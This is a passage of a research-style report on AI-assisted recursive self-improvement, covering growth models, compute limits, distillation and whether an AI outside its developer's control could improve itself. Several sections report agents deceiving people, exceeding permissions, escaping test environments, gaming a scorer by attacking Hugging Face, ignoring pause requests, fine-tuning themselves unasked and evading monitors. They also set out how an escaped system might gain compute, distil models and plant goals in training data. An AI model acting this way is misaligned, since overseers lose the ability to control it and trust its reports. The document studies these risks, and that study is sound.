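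The gains carried over to four benchmarks that were not used to select the changes. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection set. This is stronger evidence of transfer than PostTrainBench provides.

But the main run was less recursive than the title suggests. Weco's human-engineered agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, was the outer agent throughout, so the agent revising the code did not improve as the code did. The inner agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

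Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test", in which they put one of the improved agents in the outer role and compared it with the human-engineered agent over three runs each. Average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The improved agent seemed to approach its final score sooner, after about 20 steps rather than 40, but the runs varied too much to support a conclusion. This is the most direct test here of whether improvements lead to further improvements, and so far it shows no clear advantage for the improved agent.

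Better harnesses can raise an AI system's capabilities unnoticed even if the pace of harness improvement never increases. A developer who has tested a model thoroughly with one harness may still not know what it can do with a better one, and changing the harness involves no new training run that would prompt more tests.

### What stops these loops

A self-improvement loop can improve only what its check measures. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement works best with strong checks, such as formal proof checkers, and worst when a model judges itself. They cite earlier work showing that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside information, and sometimes make it worse. The choice of a worthwhile research question is even harder to improve this way, because no program can check it.

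Stronger checks may also reduce cheating. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often their agents wrote chip code that did well in an isolated speed test but lost that advantage in real use. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, although the researchers had not selected for this. Hiding the selection scores from the inner agents may have helped, but the researchers could not tell which changes were responsible.

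Self-generated data also tends to lose variety. If 1% of a model's correct answers use an unusual method, a sample of 100 will contain none 37% of the time. A model trained on that sample becomes less likely to use the method, so the next sample is even less likely to include it. Over many rounds, the model can lose rare knowledge and its outputs can get worse, which researchers call model collapse. Easy problems can also crowd out hard ones. If half the problems have a pass rate of 50% and the other half 2%, about 96% of the correct answers will come from the easy half.

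Developers can limit the number of answers they keep per problem and mix in data written by people. Agents don't always take these precautions. In 22 of 100 sampled early practice sessions from Gao and colleagues' work, the agent used a training set made up mostly of synthetic data, which the researchers counted as a fault.

The base model sets another limit. A harness with better prompts and search can help a model use its abilities, but it can't supply all the knowledge or skill the model lacks. Post-training can add some of what's missing, though small models gain less. For example, DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning barely helped its early models on AIME.

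More computation does not always help. In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped making progress after about five hours, with five more remaining. In Weco's experiment, however, cost was a serious constraint. Testing each new version of the agent cost more than proposing it, and Srikanth and colleagues could not afford enough runs to get a conclusive result from the ignition test.

An agent could get past the limits of its base model by pretraining a new one, but that is a much larger project than any of these experiments. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter student from the earlier cost example would take one H100 about 150 years at the chip speed assumed there, more than 130,000 times the 10 hours allowed in PostTrainBench. An agent with little hardware would have to start from a model that someone else had pretrained.

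## Does AI-assisted research speed itself up?

AI now helps with a lot of AI research, but each improvement doesn't necessarily make the next one come sooner, because research also gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Weco's ignition test, a small experiment on this question, was inconclusive, so most of the evidence about whole companies comes from growth models that economists have fitted to past progress. The models' estimates fall close to the line between progress that speeds itself up and progress that slows down.

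A tool that doubles every researcher's output gives progress a single boost. This differs from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and chips stays the same.

### The simplest growth model

Let S be the level of AI software, on a scale where S doubles when the same chips can do twice as much AI research. Let R be the cumulative research input, meaning all the research effort up to now. The simplest model links them by a power:

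$$S = R^{\,r}$$

The exponent r, called the returns parameter, is the number of times S doubles each time R doubles. With r = 1.2, for instance, doubling the total research ever done would multiply S by about 2.3.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. The research done each month is then proportional to S:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = kS$$

For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But S has doubled in the meantime, so the research goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

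$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes about 5.3 months with r = 1.2 and about 7.1 months with r = 0.8. The gap looks small, but it compounds.

| r | Second doubling | First ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | About 12 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
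| 1.2 | 5.3 months | About 3.1 years |
| 2.0 | 4.2 months | About 1.7 years |

If r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that S becomes infinite in the formula after a finite time, about 4.6 years for r = 1.2. Physical limits would push r below 1 long before then.

Progress with r below 1 can still be fast for a while. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), consider a case where the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. A developer that tests its models twice a year could miss a lot of growth even without a runaway loop.

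The model makes several strong assumptions. It assumes that people do none of the research, that chips matter only for running AI researchers, and that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done, although in practice they would duplicate some of each other's work. It also assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, without months of retraining, and that r stays constant. The assumption that people do none of the research is the furthest from how companies worked in late 2026.

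### What past progress suggests about r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Eth and Davidson estimate an r of about 4 for computer algorithms in general, because the median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7% a year. They advise treating this figure with extra caution.

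Eth and Davidson put more weight on estimates of r by Epoch AI. For image recognition, Epoch's median was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after pretraining, and Eth and Davidson thought each omission might justify raising r by up to a factor of two. This gave them a range of about 1 to 4.

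They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, whereas their scenario holds it fixed. The adjustments are informed guesses, and they affect the answer at least as much as the measurements do.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, cite a central estimate of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Assuming AI has fully automated the research, and leaving aside obstacles such as regulation, they put the chance that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50%. Adding AI-designed chips raised their estimate to about 75%, and adding chip factories built by AI and robots raised it to about 90%. These extra feedback loops would be harder to hide, since factories take up space and need suppliers.

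### Can better thinking replace experiments?

The most important objection is that AI research needs chips to run the experiments that test ideas, as well as to run the AI researchers. A million brilliant researchers sharing one small cluster would spend most of their time waiting for it. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, among others, have argued that compute would hold back a software-only acceleration in this way.

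Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add research compute K to the model alongside research labour L, which includes both people and AI:

$$F = \left[\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

F is the effective research effort, and γ sets the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can stand in for compute. Suppose both start at 1 and have equal weight, and then labour grows while compute stays fixed. Research effort grows as follows:

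| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| Unlimited | 2-fold | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If σ is above 1, careful thought can replace experiments well enough that progress still accelerates when r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. With r = 1.2 and equal weights, that product is 0.6, and a six-month doubling would be followed by one taking about 7.6 months instead of 5.3.

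If σ is below 1, experiments eventually limit research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest compute and labor are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

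But the models that companies were trying to improve also grew, so a useful experiment needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

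Neither estimate is strong evidence. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the negative estimate, because it fixes in advance how many frontier-sized experiments a company can run.

### The replies to the compute objection

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, pick the most informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could focus on prompting, tools and fine-tuning, which need less compute.

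Reducing the compute each experiment needs solves the problem only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments well below frontier scale. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm also lets the company train a more capable frontier model with the same compute, so the number of frontier-scale experiments it can run stays the same.

There is some evidence that small experiments can predict the results of larger ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments makes research more productive without changing the condition for acceleration. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to escape the compute bottleneck this way.

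Retraining causes a separate delay, because pretraining a frontier model can take months. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. They think retraining would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

They also concede that researchers may have found new algorithms so readily because growing computing power kept opening up new scales to explore. If so, the easy discoveries would run out sooner with fixed hardware, and this problem seems at least as serious as the previous one.

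### Capability and efficiency

The basic model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) drops this assumption by separating progress in capability from progress in efficiency. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much research it does per unit of compute on those tasks.

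A self-sustaining acceleration needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides annual efficiency growth of 0.92 by annual growth in research staff of 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale, and gets 1.07. In the simplest model, that would shorten a doubling time of six months to about 5.7 months. For capability, he gets 3.45 using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. He assumes AI can do every task up to that length and estimates how research work is spread over longer tasks.

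The capability figure looks too generous. In his baseline, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work, and the horizon has doubled roughly every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, AI would take over about 92% of the remaining work every year. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own ratings, in which no area of its research had reached full autonomy by August 2026. METR's tasks are also much better specified than most research.

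When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and uncertainty about its growth rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it doesn't answer Whitfill and Wu's objection.

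### Is the loop strong enough now?

The models so far mostly ask what would happen under full or very fast automation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the research. They trace a path from better algorithms to more capable AI, from more capable AI to more research, and from more research to better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of the three links exceeds 1:

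$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The ratio g_A/g_R is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, so it plays the same role as r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. The last term measures how much a more efficient algorithm raises capability. They put it at 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

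The middle term is how much research effort grows for each extra index point. Nobody has measured it well, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated that it would need to be 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point, for the condition to hold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

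The estimate of the actual figure starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the feedback loop has a little over half the strength it would need to speed itself up.

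The fourfold gain is self-reported and probably too high. It also covers only people's productivity, while research effort includes compute, which AI doesn't make more plentiful. Both problems suggest that the true figure is below 9%. But 9% is an average, and newer models seem to help more than older ones did. For instance, if productivity had doubled over the first ten points and doubled again over the last six, the figure for those last six would be about 12%.

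This is why Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger but is not yet self-sustaining. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth shows how much OpenAI values the agents, but heavier use also counts as extra research input, so if algorithms don't improve correspondingly faster, the returns to research have fallen.

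The 12-fold gain from Anthropic's informal October polls would just reach the threshold if it were spread over the same 16 points. But the internal model behind those estimates probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points.

The 15% threshold is itself shaky. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the choice between them can reverse the conclusion. The table keeps their other inputs fixed:

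| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, at frontier scale) | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, the value they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all of training, a higher estimate) | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, the current 9% would already be enough. Tadepalli's results are most sensitive to nearly the same quantity, so better measurements of efficiency inside the leading companies would probably do more to settle the question than further modelling.

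### Why an acceleration might stall

Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of the work and the remaining parts then limit progress. Suppose training a model has two steps, each using half the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one step by a factor of 100, the whole process still needs about half as much compute as before. Progress would look very fast for a while and then depend almost entirely on the other step.

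One of METR's experiments shows the same pattern in a single task. It compared the cost of using agents and people to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This suggests that agents may quickly exhaust the improvements they can find, although the agents' curve comes from one run.

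An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become far better at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, without improving much at work that is harder to judge. The economic effect would then be small, but AI could still get better at hacking quickly, since a computer can often check whether an attack worked.

### What the pace of progress shows

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This speed-up came before coding agents were in wide use, so AI-assisted research is unlikely to have caused most of it. The pace has barely changed since, although AI began doing much more of the research during this period. Epoch put the pace at about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025, and at 14 points a year since September 2024 in data up to September 2026.

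A strong loop should have begun to show up in these figures. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply a rise of about 17 points a year, not far from what Epoch observes. If AI had doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, the rise would be about 24 points. The steady rise is therefore evidence against a large acceleration so far, although better algorithms take time to reach released models. AI's help may also have kept progress from slowing as research got harder.

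Anthropic uses a more direct test: whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the rate of progress. In September 2026 it concluded that AI had not. If progress is measured in points on Epoch's index, the test is demanding, because with compute growing as before, algorithmic progress would have to become more than three times as fast to double the overall rate.

METR's more recent assessment, from October, found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This is consistent with the negative result if the speed-up was less than twofold or had not lasted long enough to count as sustained.

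Neither the index nor the twofold test can show whether the loop sustains itself, as Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes clear. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\text{research gain from better AI}\times\text{share that reaches the next system}}{\text{rate at which progress gets harder}}$$

Suppose an improvement in AI makes later research 3% more productive, but only half of that gain survives testing and reaches the next system. If the same improvement makes further progress 2% harder, the reproduction number is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the effect dies away. If the number is above 1, the effect grows from one development cycle to the next. Cunningham and colleagues derive nearly the same condition from economics.

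Burtsev's main addition is to account for time. A company that buys more chips or hires more people can speed up without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. A loop with a reproduction number just above 1 may also grow too slowly for anyone to notice, and long development cycles slow it further. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an initial gain could grow by at most about half every six months, however much research the company did in between.

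His model also allows an acceleration to end when one approach to AI runs out of easy improvements, and to begin again after a breakthrough. He chose his parameters to illustrate these possibilities, so his simulated dates are not forecasts. A company could already be just above the threshold even if the index is steady, so it is worth measuring the strength of the loop directly.

### Where distillation enters the models

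Distillation spreads existing capability and makes it cheaper to use. It counts as efficiency in Tadepalli's model because a smaller student that does a task as well as its teacher lets a company run more copies on the same chips. If the student costs a tenth as much to run, the company can have ten times as many AI researchers. But research effort would rise only 1.8-fold in the earlier example with σ = 0.5, and the frontier would move only when those researchers discovered something new.

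The saving is also hard to repeat. Once a student performs as well as its teacher at the lowest practical cost, further distillation requires developing a better teacher. Distillation therefore boosts the loop without raising r.

Distillation may even make r look higher than it is. Tadepalli's main source for efficiency growth is the falling cost of reaching a fixed score with open-weight models. Some of these models probably learned from stronger ones, and a frontier developer with nobody ahead to learn from could not make the same gains. His estimate of r for efficiency, 1.07, would drop below 1 if efficiency growth were only about 7% lower.

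Distillation between companies fits best into Burtsev's model of several developers. Suppose each of two developers has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself and passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other. The combined number is 1.1, so together they sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. If one developer only copies the other and the leader gets nothing back, the combined number stays at 0.7. The copier catches up faster, but the leader's progress doesn't speed up. That would change if the copier used its new capability for original research and the leader could learn from the results.

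## Could an AI system outside its developer's control use these routes, and would it?

A system outside its developer's control would probably start with distillation. It would have far fewer chips than the leading companies, but it could learn from the models they sell or give away. At the prices in the earlier cost example, fine-tuning a downloaded model on a stronger model's answers costs roughly $15,000 to $70,000 per round, which is fairly affordable. Keeping the chips and accounts long enough to finish would be harder, and the system would also need some reason to train a better model. Outside of tests, no incident made public by November 2026 is known to involve an AI system making itself more capable without permission.

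### What each route needs

An AI agent doesn't normally have access to its own weights. It exchanges text with the servers that hold them, much as a customer does. To train itself further, it would first have to get access to the weight files. Without them, it could still train a different model, such as an open one, and hand its work over to that model.

The table compares an unauthorised system on its developer's machines, an unauthorised system running elsewhere, and an openly released model that people improve.

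| Need | Unauthorised, inside a company | Unauthorised, running elsewhere | Open model improved by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own weights | Nearby, but restricted | It needs a copy | Free to download |
| A pretrained student | The company has many | Free to download | The open model itself |
| A teacher | The company's other models | Commercial accounts or open models | Commercial accounts or open models |
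| Hardware | The company's chips | Rented or stolen chips | Rented or bought chips |
| Money | Little or none | It must earn or steal it | People pay |
| Time | Until the company notices | Until someone cuts it off | As long as people keep paying |
| A way to check results | The company's tests | Public tests and automatic checks | The same, plus human judgement |

The pretrained student is the cheapest item, because other people have already paid the millions of dollars it cost to make. Training it doesn't take much hardware either. The run in the cost example needed about 850 chip-hours, which a server with eight chips could supply in four and a half days. A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so the same run would use about 0.04% of one day's computing. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers install tools to detect agents using large amounts of compute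 in unintended ways, but a run this small might not count as a large amount.

Running a frontier-sized model costs more. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least nine chips, which in practice means two eight-chip servers. At $2 per chip-hour, running one copy would cost about $280,000 a year. Training all of its weights would take several times as much memory. An escaped system of that size would need a steady income before it could spend anything on improving itself.

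An unauthorised system inside a company is constrained mainly by its access to the weights and the time before someone notices. Money and hardware matter more to a system running elsewhere. People with an open model face few of these problems. They can buy chips, open accounts and try again when a run fails, so theirs is by far the easiest of the three cases. Clymer and colleagues add that thieves who steal AI software capable of research could build more powerful systems without recruiting talented researchers.

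The available teachers limit how much a system can gain from distillation. A system well behind the frontier can choose from many stronger teachers. One that is already among the best might still learn from other companies' models in subjects where they are stronger, but otherwise it would have to rely on its own checked answers or on new research. A system in hiding couldn't easily ask experts to judge results that a program couldn't check.

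### What METR found at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was the first assessment of whether agents inside AI companies could get and keep such resources. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how well such a deployment would survive attempts to stop it.

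METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

When progress was easy to verify, the agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. These weaknesses matter more for staying hidden than for training a model.

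On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to finish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR's report documents 44 incidents. They included breaking out of test environments, making up results and covering up evidence. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

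Company monitoring caught many instances of bad behaviour, though its quality varied. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Current models have to do their hard thinking in text that a company can read, so METR thought these models would find it very hard to evade monitoring as the researcher did.

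METR assessed whether agents could start a deployment and keep it running, not whether they could use it to train a better model. The two questions are closely connected, because one round of fine-tuning could plausibly fit into a small deployment lasting a few days, but a long series of training runs, each building on the last, would need the robustness that METR found lacking.

METR was open about the assessment's limits. Companies could withdraw without public notice, and they could redact private information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. It still stands by its conclusions.

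A more serious problem is the assessment's age. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. There was no sign of a second report by early November. METR's *Featured Research* page listed only the May report in late October, and its *Updates* page lists no second report in entries up to 5 November, though it omits the first one too. On 5 November METR published its study of Anthropic's research pace, which addresses a different question. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring over three weeks of testing.

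### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents escaping control happened two months after METR's report. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of the attack, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

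METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's request. They identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated without permission and about 700 that joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a way to answer the test without solving its problems properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were worried about.

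The agents did not train themselves or another model in either account. They did become more capable as a group, because sharing discoveries let them pool work and computing power from separate tests. This gain disappears when the company stops the agents and cuts their communications, but a newly trained model would remain as a file that someone could copy. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model after the attack.

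OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during an earlier training run that contributed to the research model, and that the run then reinforced it. So OpenAI's authorised training made the model more likely to use such methods, and this didn't require any planning by the agents.

The incident also shows how much time an unauthorised system might have. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. One eight-chip server could have completed the 850-chip-hour distillation run in that time. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* compares several incidents known by early August, all from tests of hacking ability, and says that detection took at least several days and sometimes weeks or months.

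Detection was much faster in September, but stopping the system was still a problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, an OpenAI research model contacted an outside chatbot during training, against the company's restrictions. An alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but an automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. An outside chatbot could in principle serve as a teacher, but nothing indicates that the model was collecting training data.

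The closest known case of unrequested self-improvement comes from a contained test by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tuned its underlying model, without being asked, as a step towards completing its assigned task. This is evidence that an agent may choose to do this, but one contained test can't show how often it would happen elsewhere, or whether the gain would extend beyond the task.

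The public record is probably far from complete. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September. Most had not yet caused real-world harm, and some came from tests that deliberately pushed models to misbehave. An unauthorised training run could be among these incidents, or could have gone undetected.

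OpenAI has changed its controls since July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, states that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools and cuts its frontier training systems off from the live internet. If these measures work as described, a system inside OpenAI would have less time to use its resources unnoticed and would find it harder to reach outside teachers.

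### Catching up with little compute

Leike doubted that an escaped model could compete, partly because it would have too few chips. Frontier training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a system that kept the same number of chips would fall behind by that factor each year, even if it matched the leading companies' progress in algorithms. It would probably fall behind faster, since it would also have fewer chips for experiments.

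The leading companies may also be speeding up. The Indian Express reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. An escaped copy of an Anthropic model could try the same kind of research, but Anthropic could run many more copies and test many more of their ideas.

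This is a good argument against an escaped system overtaking the frontier, but a weaker one against it becoming dangerous. Suppose that the system and the frontier start at the same score on the Epoch index, that the system improves by 3 points a year while the frontier rises by 14, and that a dangerous level of ability lies 10 points above the starting score. The system reaches that level after about three years and four months, when the frontier is about 37 points ahead of it. Whether it could still do great harm depends on what other people have done with their better models by then. They might have fixed most of the software flaws it could exploit, for example, but defences against a new biological weapon could take much longer to build.

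The system could reduce its disadvantage by distilling each new commercial model from the leading companies. The models it learned from would then improve as quickly as the released frontier, without the system doing any research of its own. If companies released models six months after finishing them and the system took two months to distil each one, it would trail the best internal models by at least eight months, or about 9 points at the usual pace, but this delay would not grow.

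In practice, such a system would fall further behind because of the capacity gap, hidden reasoning traces and closed accounts. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. A system outside the company could not distil from them without breaking into its computers.

A system inside the company would have better teacher models and far more chips within reach. The Hugging Face agents used computing power from many separate tests for a shared purpose, but their access depended on OpenAI not noticing. The more compute a system takes, the more likely someone is to ask what it is for, especially when researchers are competing for chips. METR's findings suggest that a system in early 2026 could have used a small amount undetected for a limited time, which might be enough for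 distillation but not for frontier research.

An escaped system could also download a newer open model and let the new model take over its work. This might be the easiest improvement, because it requires no training. But someone else would have trained the new model, so the old system would have little reason to expect it to pursue the same goals.

### Would a system want a better successor?

An AI system might avoid self-improvement because it couldn't be sure its successor would share its goals. The legal scholar Peter Salib makes this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), and Leike raises the same difficulty more briefly. Both start from the fact that developers can't reliably give a model the goals they want. A system training its own successor would face the same problem. A more capable successor with different goals could override the original, just as a very capable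 AI system might override people. A system that understood this would have a reason to wait until it knew how to pass on its goals.

The argument assumes that the system has goals for the future and cares whether they survive its replacement. Even then, refusing to improve is not always the safer choice. Let *s* be the system's chance of achieving its goals as it is, *w* the chance that an improved version would achieve whatever goals it had, and *p* the chance that the improved version would share the original's goals. Improvement is then the better gamble when

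$$p \times w > s$$

If the original has a 1% chance and an improved version would have a 20% chance, the original should take the gamble whenever *p* is above 5%. If the original already has a 15% chance, *p* has to be above 75%. This treats a successor with the wrong goals as no worse than failure, though it may be worse. Still, the argument seems to apply more strongly to a system that is already doing well than to one that expects to be shut down or become outdated, as an escaped system might.

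A system could try to preserve its goals by improving in small steps and checking them after each one. A brief round of fine-tuning changes a model much less than training a new one from scratch. But even if each update had a 99% chance of preserving the system's goals, a series of 50 would preserve them only about 60% of the time. Lu's results suggest that a system could use its old version as a teacher to restore behaviour that an update had weakened. It would still need to notice what had changed, and a successor with different goals could behave the same way in every test.

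Another reply is that closely related models may share goals without special effort. Subliminal learning offers some evidence for this, but the effect is fragile and has been seen mostly with simple preferences, so a system with complicated goals would be taking a large risk if it relied on it.

The Hugging Face agents are weak evidence that related systems can work together. Some stopped working on their own tasks and looked for access and information that would help the group. They also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Most ran on the same weights, so their cooperation provides little evidence about a successor whose weights have changed.

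A system that helps train its developer's next model might have a better opportunity to pass on its goals. Clymer and colleagues warn that agents could plant dangerous goals or knowledge in the synthetic training data they write. The developer would supply the compute for the successor, and the system would not need to escape. Making those goals stick would still be difficult, but the system could try again with each new model if nobody caught it.

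The best-supported reply is that an agent might improve a model simply because doing so helps with a task. Irregular's agent and the PostTrainBench agents that used a commercial model against instructions are examples. Neither case requires a system with long-term plans or worries about its future. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. In his view, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, but the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

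An agent like this has no long-term goals that a successor might fail to share, so the alignment problem gives it no reason to hold back. It also has no reason to keep improving after the task is done. Unauthorised training by current systems therefore seems more likely to be brief and narrow than part of a sustained effort to become more powerful. Longer tasks could change this, because an agent told to raise a score over several months would have a reason to make many rounds of improvements and to keep its access to the chips it was using.

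## Can developers measure capability as fast as it grows?

Developers can still measure how well a model does short, well-defined tasks, but by late 2026 they were struggling to measure how well it does the long engineering and research tasks that matter most for self-improvement. The best-known test had reached its ceiling in the first half of the year, and a full round takes a week or two. Models keep improving between rounds, and post-training can change a model that has already passed. A test can also miss abilities that better tools or further training would bring out.

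### Tests reach their ceiling

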